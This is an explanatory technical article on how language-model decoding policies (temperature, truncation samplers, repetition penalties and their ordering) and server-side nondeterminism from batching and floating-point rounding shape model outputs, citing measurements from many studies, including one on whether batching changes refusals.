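# Sampling Randomness in Deployed Language Models: Specifying and Measuring the Risks

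## How a model's probabilities become text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A separate, much simpler program uses these probabilities to pick one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the output is finished. The full rule for picking is called the decoding policy, and it includes settings such as temperature and top-p. With the same network and the same question, one policy can produce a sensible answer, another a paragraph that repeats a single sentence, and a third nonsense.

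A language model writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can produce, and often has more than 100,000 entries. The model goes through the steps below once for each token, so several hundred times for a page of text.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

At each step the network gives every token i in the vocabulary a raw score z_i, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

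p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. The exponential makes every score positive, so every token in the vocabulary gets some probability, even if it would make no sense as the next word. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and the vocabulary holds only four words, with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
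|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| salty | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| cold | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| purple | 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Temperature changes the ratios between the words' probabilities but not their ranking, because p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T). "Hot" is about 20 times as likely as "purple" at T = 1, about 400 times as likely at T = 0.5, and only 4.5 times as likely at T = 2. As T grows without limit, the four probabilities approach a quarter each, and as T shrinks towards zero, the probability of "hot" approaches 1.

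At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula divides by zero and is undefined. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that many programs treat "temperature 0", by convention, as an instruction to skip the random draw and take the token with the largest logit. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), defines the setting the same way. This policy is called greedy decoding. In theory it gives the same output for the same prompt every time, but on real servers it often doesn't.

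Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable text, although people often assume it does. Suppose the most probable first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first text, which has a total probability of 0.18, and misses the second, which has 0.36. Checking every possible text is infeasible unless the texts are very short. The usual compromise is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and drops the rest.

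### Rules that remove unlikely tokens

"Purple" has a 3% chance at T = 1. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens, which together can hold a good share of the probability. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed this "unreliable tail" for the incoherent text they got when sampling from the full distribution. Truncation rules cut off the tail before a token is drawn. They set the probability of the removed tokens to zero and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

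Top-k, the simplest of these methods, keeps the k most likely tokens. Its weakness is that k stays fixed while the model's certainty varies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples. After "2 + 2 =", nearly all the probability is on "4", but top-k with k = 50 also keeps 49 wrong answers. After "I enjoy eating", dozens of foods are reasonable, and k = 5 excludes most of them.

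Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens it keeps varies. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "hot" and "salty" add up to only 0.88, so top-p also keeps "cold". At T = 0.5, the first two add up to 0.98, so it keeps only those. At T = 2, the first three add up to only 0.898, so it keeps all four words, including "purple". Changing the temperature can therefore change how many tokens top-p keeps, even when p stays the same.

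Min-p instead sets its cutoff relative to the probability of the most likely token. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines it as keeping every token whose probability is at least p_base × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the top token, and recommends a p_base between 0.05 and 0.1. One of the paper's examples asks for the word after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 and 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p kept "water", "a" and "moisture" among the candidates, while min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight".

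Min-p is less sensitive to temperature than top-p, but temperature still affects it. In terms of logits, min-p keeps token i if z_i ≥ z_max + T × ln(p_base). With p_base = 0.1, the logarithm is about −2.3, so min-p keeps any token within about 2.3 logits of the top one at T = 1, and within about 4.6 at T = 2. In the soup example, it keeps the same two, three and four words as top-p did.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, worked on the logits directly. They found that the great majority of logits form a bell-shaped distribution, while a few lie far above it. In one example from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top logit was about ten standard deviations above the mean. Their rule keeps every token with z_i ≥ z_max − nσ, where σ is the standard deviation of all the logits at that step and n is usually 1. Dividing every logit by the temperature T also divides σ and each token's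 gap to the top logit by T, so the rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature. In the soup example, σ is 1.12 and the cutoff is 1.88, which leaves "hot" and "salty" whether T is 0.5 or 2.

### Penalties for repeating

Penalties also change the logits, but they depend on which tokens have already appeared. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the oldest penalty in common use in *CTRL*. They divided the logit of every token generated so far by a number θ, and found that θ of about 1.2 with greedy decoding gave a good balance between truthful text and avoiding repetition. If "hot" has already appeared, θ = 1.2 lowers its logit from 3 to 2.5 and its probability at T = 1 from 0.64 to 0.52.

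Dividing a logit by θ lowers it by an amount that depends on its absolute size, even though the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but dividing 13 by 1.2 lowers it by 2.2, whereas dividing 3 by 1.2 lowers it by only 0.5. The probability of "hot" would then fall to 0.17. The same θ can therefore have a stronger effect in one model than in another. Dividing a negative logit brings it closer to zero, which would make the repeated token more likely, so implementations commonly multiply negative logits by θ instead.

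Presence and frequency penalties avoid both problems by subtracting. A presence penalty takes a flat amount off the logit of any token that has appeared at all, and a frequency penalty takes off an amount proportional to how often it has appeared:

z_i′ = z_i − a × [1 if token i has appeared, otherwise 0] − b × (number of times it has appeared)

In vLLM, the repetition penalty applies to tokens that have appeared in either the prompt or the generated text, while the frequency penalty applies only to tokens that have appeared in the generated text. If a user asks about a drug by name, the repetition penalty therefore makes that name less likely in the answer.

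All of these penalties act on single tokens, regardless of why a token is repeated. A line break or a speaker's name has to recur in a dialogue, but it is penalized as much as a token that starts a loop. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes DRY, a penalty that looks for repeated sequences instead. If choosing a token would extend a run of n tokens that already occurred earlier in the text, and n exceeds an allowed length L, DRY subtracts λβ^(n−L) from that token's logit. When β is above 1, the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeated run. Most tokens at most steps are not penalized. No-repeat n-gram blocking is a blunter method that forbids any sequence of a set length from occurring twice.

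### Why the order of the steps matters

A policy that lists "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" is incomplete because the result depends on which setting the software applies first. If it applies temperature first, the probabilities flatten, top-p keeps all four soup words because all are needed to reach 0.9, and "purple" comes up in one draw out of ten. If it applies top-p first, top-p removes "purple" based on the T = 1 probabilities, so the word never comes up. Temperature then spreads the probability over the other three words as 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

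The gap is much larger with a full vocabulary. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens each truncation method kept at one step of a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, with temperature applied first. Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 increased the number kept by top-p 0.9 from 4 to 51,845, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000. The number kept by min-p rose from 4 to 8, and top-nσ kept 3 at both temperatures.

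They then reversed the order, applying truncation before temperature, to test whether the growing set had caused the damage. Four models wrote texts of 8,000 tokens, and another language model graded passages from 1 to 10. With min-p at T = 3, the average score was 1.1 with temperature first and 4.6 with truncation first, and the latter matched the score at T = 1. Top-p improved only from 1.0 to 2.6, compared with 4.7 at T = 1, because on uncertain steps it keeps tokens from the tail even at T = 1. For top-k and top-nσ, the order doesn't affect which tokens survive.

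Software packages apply temperature, truncation and penalties in different orders. Roush and colleagues report that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncation, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, applies it afterward. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server* confirms this order for llama.cpp, with a default chain that starts with penalties, goes through the truncation rules and ends with temperature. It also lists default values of 0.80 for temperature, 40 for top-k, 0.95 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p, with penalties switched off, so three truncation rules apply even if the user sets nothing. The mistral.rs documentation gives another order in *Sampling parameters*, with temperature first and penalties last. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) defines top-p as a cut on the model's own probabilities,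 with temperature applied inside it, which is the reverse of what most of these engines do.

The order can determine whether the output is readable at temperatures above 1, but it matters much less below 1, where the wrong order might let in "cold" with a probability of 0.02.

### How one token redirects the rest

Once the policy has picked a token, the program appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, so the next logits depend on everything so far, including that token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

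Keskar and colleagues used the question of Australia's capital to show how sampling can cause errors. A well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra and a little on Melbourne, Sydney and other cities. Greedy decoding picks Canberra. Sampling will occasionally draw "Melbourne", and the network then computes likely continuations of a text that already names Melbourne as the capital. A later sentence may correct the error, but the ordinary generation loop has no step that deletes a token.

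A longer output has more chances to include a stray token, and reasoning models and agents, both now common, produce very long outputs. A reasoning model is trained to write out its working before it answers, often over tens of thousands of tokens, all generated by the same loop. An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out what the model writes, for instance by running a command or editing a file, then adds the result to the text and calls the model again until the task is done. In a chat, a stray token might produce one odd sentence, but the coding agents that Roush and colleagues tested ran tens to a few hundred commands per task, and a single malformed command could end the attempt.

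### Distribution, policy and behaviour

The model's distribution, p, is the set of probabilities that the network assigns at temperature T = 1, before any truncation or penalty. It depends on the weights and the text so far, including the prompt. The decoding policy turns p into a second distribution, q, and the program samples from q. Behaviour is what a user sees, usually one complete output sampled for a prompt. The probability of a kind of behaviour, such as a wrong answer, is the total probability under q of all outputs of that kind.

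Distinguishing the model's distribution, p, from the decoding method stops people from blaming the wrong one for a bad output. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, a passage about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university endlessly, while sampling from the full distribution produced a director called Chuperas Omwell and a mention of "Bolivian Cavalleros". The weights and the prompt were identical, so neither output alone shows what p looked like. People can also blame the decoding method for a fault in the model. If p puts 95% on a wrong answer, no reasonable temperature will make the right one common.

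People who run open-weight models set the entire sampling policy themselves, either deliberately or by accepting defaults. Providers of closed models mostly set it for their users, so Roush and colleagues could test only open models.

Text generation can fail in several ways. A loose policy at high temperature admits unlikely tokens until the text becomes incoherent. Greedy and nearly greedy policies tend to fall into loops, repeating the same words or reasoning steps. Irrelevant words in the prompt can shift p before any policy acts on it, which is called priming. A model may also show confident repetition, giving the same answer in draw after draw with no sign of doubt, whether or not the answer is right. A harmful output too rare to appear in a few test draws can still be almost certain to occur at least once in a million draws.

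## Why the same prompt can give different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the decoding policy is greedy and has no random step, so identical logits would always produce identical text. But on a real server the logits still differ slightly between runs, because the hardware rounds its results and the rounding depends on what else the server is doing at the time. This variation is called serving nondeterminism.

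Policy randomness is also easier to control than serving nondeterminism. Programs take their random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed therefore repeats a random draw exactly, provided the logits are also the same. Serving nondeterminism doesn't come from a seeded generator, so it can't be controlled this way.

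### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 1,000 and 4, gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

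Language models often run in a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits, while FP32 keeps about seven but takes twice the memory. Each logit is the result of a long chain of sums, many with thousands of terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example of eight numbers whose rounded total can take 102 different values depending on the order in which they are added.

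Thinking Machines Lab rejected the common explanation that the order of additions changes between runs because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. When a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit, and the operations in a model's ordinary forward pass don't add numbers in order of arrival.

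The order of addition changes because of other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch because this is much more efficient than handling them one by one. A large batch has enough work to give each core whole sums to compute. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits long sums into pieces, spreads them over the cores and adds up the partial results. A sum computed from left to right as a + b + c + d in a large batch can become (a + b) + (c + d) in a small one. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The change in order shifts the last digits of the logits, but no text leaks from one user to another.

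A server also groups the sums differently when it reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and then generates 50, which can change the result (Xin, Feng and colleagues, *Detent*, 2026). In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the choice of sub-network can depend on which other tokens are in the batch (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, *DiFR*, 2025).

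The claim that a forward pass repeats exactly when the batch does has at least one exception. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that a rerun within the same process on Nvidia's GH200 hardware matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions. The researchers traced the mismatch to one attention routine in an Nvidia library, and reruns were identical with that routine switched off.

### From a near-tie to a different text

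A shift in the last digits of a logit changes which token is picked only when the top two tokens are almost level. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and it generated the rest of each answer from a different text.

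Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how often this happens. They ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then repeated them on a server receiving six requests a second. Typically the two versions agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. After the first mismatch, though, most had almost no further run of matching tokens. (One extra word moves every later token by one place, so a count by position probably makes the texts look more different than they are.)

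Long outputs pass through more near-ties, so reasoning models are affected most. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered a set of math problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point in the text with BF16, compared with 2.2% with FP32. On AIME 2024, a competition test, the model's BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so a change in one result moves the score by 3.3 points, and on the larger math set the standard deviation was about 1 point. The set-ups also differed in hardware, so someone using a single fixed server should see less variation.

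### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other variants arose at later points where the top candidate tokens had nearly equal probabilities.

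The researchers then replaced the kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation, with batch-invariant ones, which add up the numbers for a given request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For attention, the step in which the model uses the earlier text, they fixed the size of the pieces the work is split into rather than their number. An ordinary kernel might cut 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 when it needs four cores and into fewer pieces otherwise. The new one always cuts them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same.

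The fix slowed inference. On a smaller Qwen model, a batch of 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's defaults, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The experiment used one prompt and didn't compare the quality of the 80 texts, so it is stronger evidence about the cause of the variation than about how much it matters.

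Later work has considerably reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference, though the figures come from different models and workloads. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the average slowdown was 34% with the two faster attention backends. Gond and colleagues found a worse case on the same software: when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates all text at full speed. Only for requests that need determinism, it then rechecks the text in fixed-size blocks and redoes any part that doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed shape, and performed better when all requests needed determinism.

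Xin and colleagues kept most of the fast kernels and held constant only the few batch-dependent values that the software uses to choose among them. After tuning for the expected traffic, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. It can be much slower if the traffic changes and nobody retunes it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone furthest in adopting batch invariance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and serving, and calls the added decoding overhead negligible. Batch-invariant mode is still an optional beta feature in vLLM, according to the project's *Batch Invariance*.

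### Whether batching changes refusals

"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, so a change from one to the other matters less than a change from refusing a harmful request to complying with it. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested for changed refusals by giving models the same prompts under different batch conditions, always with greedy decoding. Some prompts tested safety, including requests a model should refuse. Others tested knowledge and reasoning as a control, to check whether changed refusals simply reflected a general tendency for outputs to change.

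In the first study, on three small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automatic scorer's labels changed for 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the control comparisons. Much of this apparent weakness in refusals seems to have come from the scorer. Of 63 flagged cases that Kadadekar read by hand, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the label had changed because a refusal was worded differently. Correcting for this lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, but no second reviewer checked Kadadekar's judgements.

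The gap between safety and control prompts disappeared in a larger study of 15 models, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as control labels. The rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. It was higher in models whose text changed more often under batching (a correlation of 0.91), but the type of safety training did not predict it. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. This study used automatic scoring throughout, so its absolute rates may be too high for the same reason as before.

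A third study varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect, but it could only have detected an effect of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards the unsafe answer. Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had really shared a batch in only 22% of cases, so these results are hard to interpret.

The last study gives the most convincing evidence about the cause. Kadadekar took 55 cases that had changed label earlier and reran them on one server. With standard vLLM, 22 changed label again. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or text changed. Batching can therefore change whether a model refuses, at least in small models, but it does so rarely and usually on prompts where the model was already nearly undecided. Graders that are language models can also vary at temperature 0, which adds noise to these measurements.

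### Three kinds of stability

People who ask for "the same answer every time" may mean different things by it. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, separate three:

- Bitwise determinism: repeated runs give exactly the same output, down to the last bit.
- Distributional reproducibility: individual outputs may differ, but each kind of output keeps the same frequency across seeds, hardware and batches.
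- Semantic stability: the meaning or the outcome of the task stays the same across repeated runs and small changes to the prompt, even if the wording differs.

Sampling the word after "The soup was too" at T = 1, with a new seed each time, meets the second standard but not the other two. Any properly working server produces "hot" 64% of the time, but a given run may produce "salty" or "cold".

In a test by Xin and colleagues, outputs failed the first standard but mostly met the third. They gave a Qwen model the same 1,319 school math problems at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding. The text changed for 790 problems, but the final answer changed for only 33, and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Most users of a math tutor wouldn't care about a change in wording, but a changed answer would matter to a student who asked one of those 33 questions twice.

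Conversely, a system can be bitwise deterministic and still change its answer when the prompt is slightly reworded. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model that completes "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with "eggs" at probability 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A batch-invariant server with greedy decoding would give "eggs" every time for this prompt. A slight rewording could still change the answer to "butter", because fixing the order of addition doesn't widen the gap between the two probabilities.

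Bitwise determinism also holds only while the rest of the set-up stays fixed. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared a small Llama-type model in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Repeated BF16 runs always agreed, but BF16 and FP16 outputs agreed only 41% of the time. A provider who moves a model to new hardware can break bitwise determinism without making the model worse.

### Should servers be deterministic?

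Thinking Machines Lab argued that engineers shouldn't tolerate numerical differences just because language models are already random. Joshi and colleagues replied that deterministic inference "kills" what matters in a language model, because a single fixed output hides the distribution behind it. These positions need not conflict, since the first is about numerical differences and the second is about the distribution of possible outputs.

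The case for determinism starts with debugging, because engineers have trouble finding the cause of a fault they can't reproduce. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an example. Anthropic's servers used a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, and a compiler bug made this method return completely wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Users' reports looked like random variation, and the company's evaluations missed the problem. Batch invariance wouldn't necessarily have prevented the bug, but a fault that appears every time is much easier to track down. Joshi and colleagues agree that reproducibility helps here, and call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and regression testing.

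The need to audit providers is a limited argument for bitwise determinism, because statistical checks can work without it. A customer may want to check that a provider ran the advertised model and not a cheaper, compressed one. If the server is bitwise deterministic, the customer can rerun the request on the same set-up and compare the outputs. Karvonen and colleagues found that a shared seed is enough for a statistical check on ordinary servers. More than 98% of tokens matched between provider and checker, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. Small deviations are harder to catch. When the two sides used different GPUs, the method struggled to tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the models. Exact comparison is simpler when both sides have the same hardware and software, but often they don't.

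The third premise concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. Usually one program generates the answers and another does the training. If they compute slightly different probabilities, the trainer is learning from answers that came from a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the reward collapse partway through training. Either making the two programs' results bitwise identical or applying a standard statistical correction for the mismatch prevented the collapse. Xin and colleagues likewise saw a run collapse on an ordinary server and stay stable on theirs. Exact agreement can slow training, however. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the bitwise consistent run took 2.4 times as long.

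Joshi and colleagues argue that tests using one greedy answer per question miss a model's sensitivity to rewording, its ability to reach an answer by several routes, and rare harmful outputs. They tested 17 models on reworded versions of four language-understanding tasks and compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. With greedy decoding, Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 79% to 82% of its accuracy on the originals, compared with 85% to 91% with the vote.

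This is decent evidence for taking several samples, but not against deterministic servers. The experiment changed the temperature and the number of answers, but did not compare batch-invariant kernels with ordinary ones. Joshi and colleagues' argument goes wrong by treating the greedy setting as the "deterministic inference" that batch-invariant kernels are meant to provide, and by defining bitwise determinism in a way that rules out sampling altogether.

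### Random and reproducible at once

A seeded sampler shows why. One common method, the Gumbel-max trick, uses the seed to generate a random number g_i for each token, from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, and then picks the token with the highest value of

z_i + T × g_i

In the soup example, with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and T = 1, suppose a seed gives the numbers −0.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Adding them to the logits gives 2.7 for "hot", 3.1 for "salty", 1.4 for "cold" and 0.9 for "purple", so the program picks "salty". A different seed gives different numbers and may lead to a different word. Over many seeds, "salty" comes up 24% of the time, which is its softmax probability. The same seed with the same logits always gives the same word.

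Batch-invariant kernels keep the logits the same when the batch changes, and a fixed seed makes the sampling repeatable. LMSYS built this method into SGLang, and the example in vLLM's documentation sets a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at temperature 1 and reproduced every one bit for bit with different batches. In their tests of SGLang's own deterministic mode, however, seeded outputs changed whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. On a deterministic server, someone can run 1,000 different seeds to see the distribution of answers, then rerun the seed for any answer they want to investigate.

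Serving nondeterminism is a poor substitute for this kind of sampling. Joshi and colleagues describe nondeterminism as a signal about the model's distribution, which is true of sampling but not of rounding. In the Feynman experiment, rounding could only have changed the choice at token 103 if the model gave "Queens" and "New" nearly equal probabilities. Sampling at T = 1 would have picked them about equally often. With rounding, "Queens" appeared 992 times and "New" 8 times, a ratio that depends on the server's load and barely reflects the model's uncertainty.

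When the policy already samples, the extra variation from rounding may be hard to notice in an average. Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at temperature 0.7, and one reasoning model's BF16 accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across six set-ups, with 16 answers per problem. They attribute this largely to limited precision. However, if the chance of success on each problem were 15% or 85%, sampling error alone would be about 1.6 points over those 480 answers. Most likely, rounding makes a seeded run diverge, after which it behaves like a fresh sample. This would prevent an exact replay but have little effect on an average over many draws.

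The remaining dispute is about defaults and computing time. Joshi and colleagues don't want one fixed answer per prompt to become the norm for deployed models, which is what a provider would create by serving everyone at temperature 0 or with the same seed. If the provider instead used a fresh seed for each request and recorded it, users would still get varied answers, and an engineer could reproduce any of them on a batch-invariant server. This setup would take, at best, a few percent more computing time.

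## How unlikely tokens break long outputs

A language model predicts best when the text so far resembles its training data, and an improbable token weakens that resemblance. If sampling puts "purple" after "The soup was too", the model must continue a sentence that hardly anyone has written. Its next probabilities are less reliable, which makes another odd token more likely. Roush and colleagues describe the collapse of long outputs as a build-up of these small sampling errors, each of which moves the text further from the training data until the model can't recover.

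### Small error rates over thousands of tokens

Suppose every token has the same small probability ε of being a harmful error, whatever happened before it. The chance that an output of n tokens contains no such error is

(1 − ε)^n ≈ e^(−εn)

| Error rate per token | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 37% | 5% |
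| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 99% | 97% |

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would rarely spoil a page of text, but it would leave few long reasoning traces untouched.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one error can cause others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. Gemma 3 12B kept working correctly for longer when its context included only the most recent turns, although this method only works on tasks that don't need the older turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on model size, but it disappears when the model reasons before answering. These experiments concern wrong steps in a task, so they are only indirect evidence about unlikely tokens.

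Self-conditioning raises the error rate only after the first error, because the context contains no errors until then. At a constant rate of 1 in 10,000 per token, an output of 10,000 tokens contains one error on average. If the rate jumps to 1 in 100 after the first error, the average rises to about 37.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. A model may correct its own mistakes, and errors may be concentrated in certain outputs. If the average error rate were 1 in 10,000 tokens, but half the prompts never caused errors and the other half caused them at twice that rate, 57% of 10,000-token outputs would be clean, compared with 37% in the table.

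Measured failures look more like compounding errors than separate mistakes. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on grade-school math problems and harder multiple-choice questions. When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10.

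In the six fragile models, the share of outputs that reached the length limit or never gave a usable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a completed wrong answer didn't rise. Three of the six were about as accurate as under greedy decoding when they finished. Length also seems to matter, since the multiple-choice answers were about twice as long as the math answers, and only two models lost much accuracy on the math.

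### Why the collapse is sudden

With a large vocabulary, text goes from coherent to incoherent over a narrow range of temperatures. Suppose the best token has a logit 18 points above each of 128,000 others. At T = 1, the others have a combined probability of 0.2%. At T = 1.5 this rises to 44%, and at T = 2 to 94%. Real logits are more spread out, but the effect is the same. Each bad token remains very unlikely, but together they become more likely than the best token. Top-p 0.9 offers little protection at T = 2, because the best token has only 6% of the probability and reaching 90% requires keeping most of the vocabulary.

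Roush and colleagues measured the consequences in 29 open-weight models of 1 to 122 billion parameters. They used ten benchmarks of coding, reasoning, writing and reading, plus a test of finding facts in texts of up to a million tokens. They tested top-k, top-p, min-p, top-nσ and two newer rules, p-less and top-H. P-less keeps tokens whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws would give the same token. Top-H uses entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are, and limits the entropy of the kept tokens to a fraction of the full distribution's. In the main experiments, they applied temperature before truncation.

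In the table below, the candidate-set sizes are medians from ten models writing fiction. The coding results come from an agent running Qwen3.5-9B on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems where a fix must pass the project's own tests.

| Sampler | Tokens kept, T = 1 | Tokens kept, T = 2 | Issues resolved, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all | all | 34 | 0 | 0 |
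| Top-k 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 1 | 54 | 33 | 25 | 0 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| P-less | 1 | 21 | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

The researchers then drew 100 fresh issues and ran three Qwen3.5 models on them at T = 2. The agents resolved 46, 62 and 53 issues with top-nσ and none with top-p. Across all six comparisons of these two samplers at T = 2, top-nσ agents resolved 277 issues that top-p agents failed, and top-p agents resolved none that top-nσ agents failed.

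The agents failed because they could no longer write valid commands. One stray character or broken quotation mark can make a command unreadable to the program that runs it. At T = 1.5, agents using top-k wrote an average of 15 malformed commands per attempt and those using top-p wrote 6.6, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. At T = 2, the test program stopped the failing agents after three to nine steps, so the quality of their reasoning had little effect on the outcome.

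A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers changed top-nσ to always keep at least two tokens, even where only one made sense. Malformed commands at T = 2 rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt, and the share of issues resolved fell to 22%.

Limiting sampling to a fixed number of candidates, as top-k does, isn't enough to exclude wrong tokens. When k is 50 and only one token is right, higher temperatures give more weight to the other 49. Across 133 combinations of sampler setting and temperature, the typical number of tokens kept had a correlation of −0.77 with text quality, as graded by another language model. No combination that kept more than roughly 100 tokens per step produced usable text. Tuning the samplers mostly changed the temperature at which the text collapsed. Every top-p setting had failed by T = 1.6, while min-p lasted until about T = 1.6 with a threshold of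 0.1 and beyond T = 2.5 with a threshold of 0.3.

Scores also fell on tasks with less exacting formats. On a test of long structured outputs, such as turning a web page into a table, top-p's score fell from 29% at T = 1 to 13% at T = 1.5, while top-nσ's stayed at about 29%. When models had to find a value hidden in a million tokens of text at T = 1.5, they succeeded 59% of the time with top-p and 75% with top-nσ. The gap was smaller in shorter texts, perhaps because models are less certain of the answer in a long one. But longer inputs don't always make the choice of sampler more important. When models continued novels from different points, the gap between samplers didn't depend on how much of the novel they had already read.

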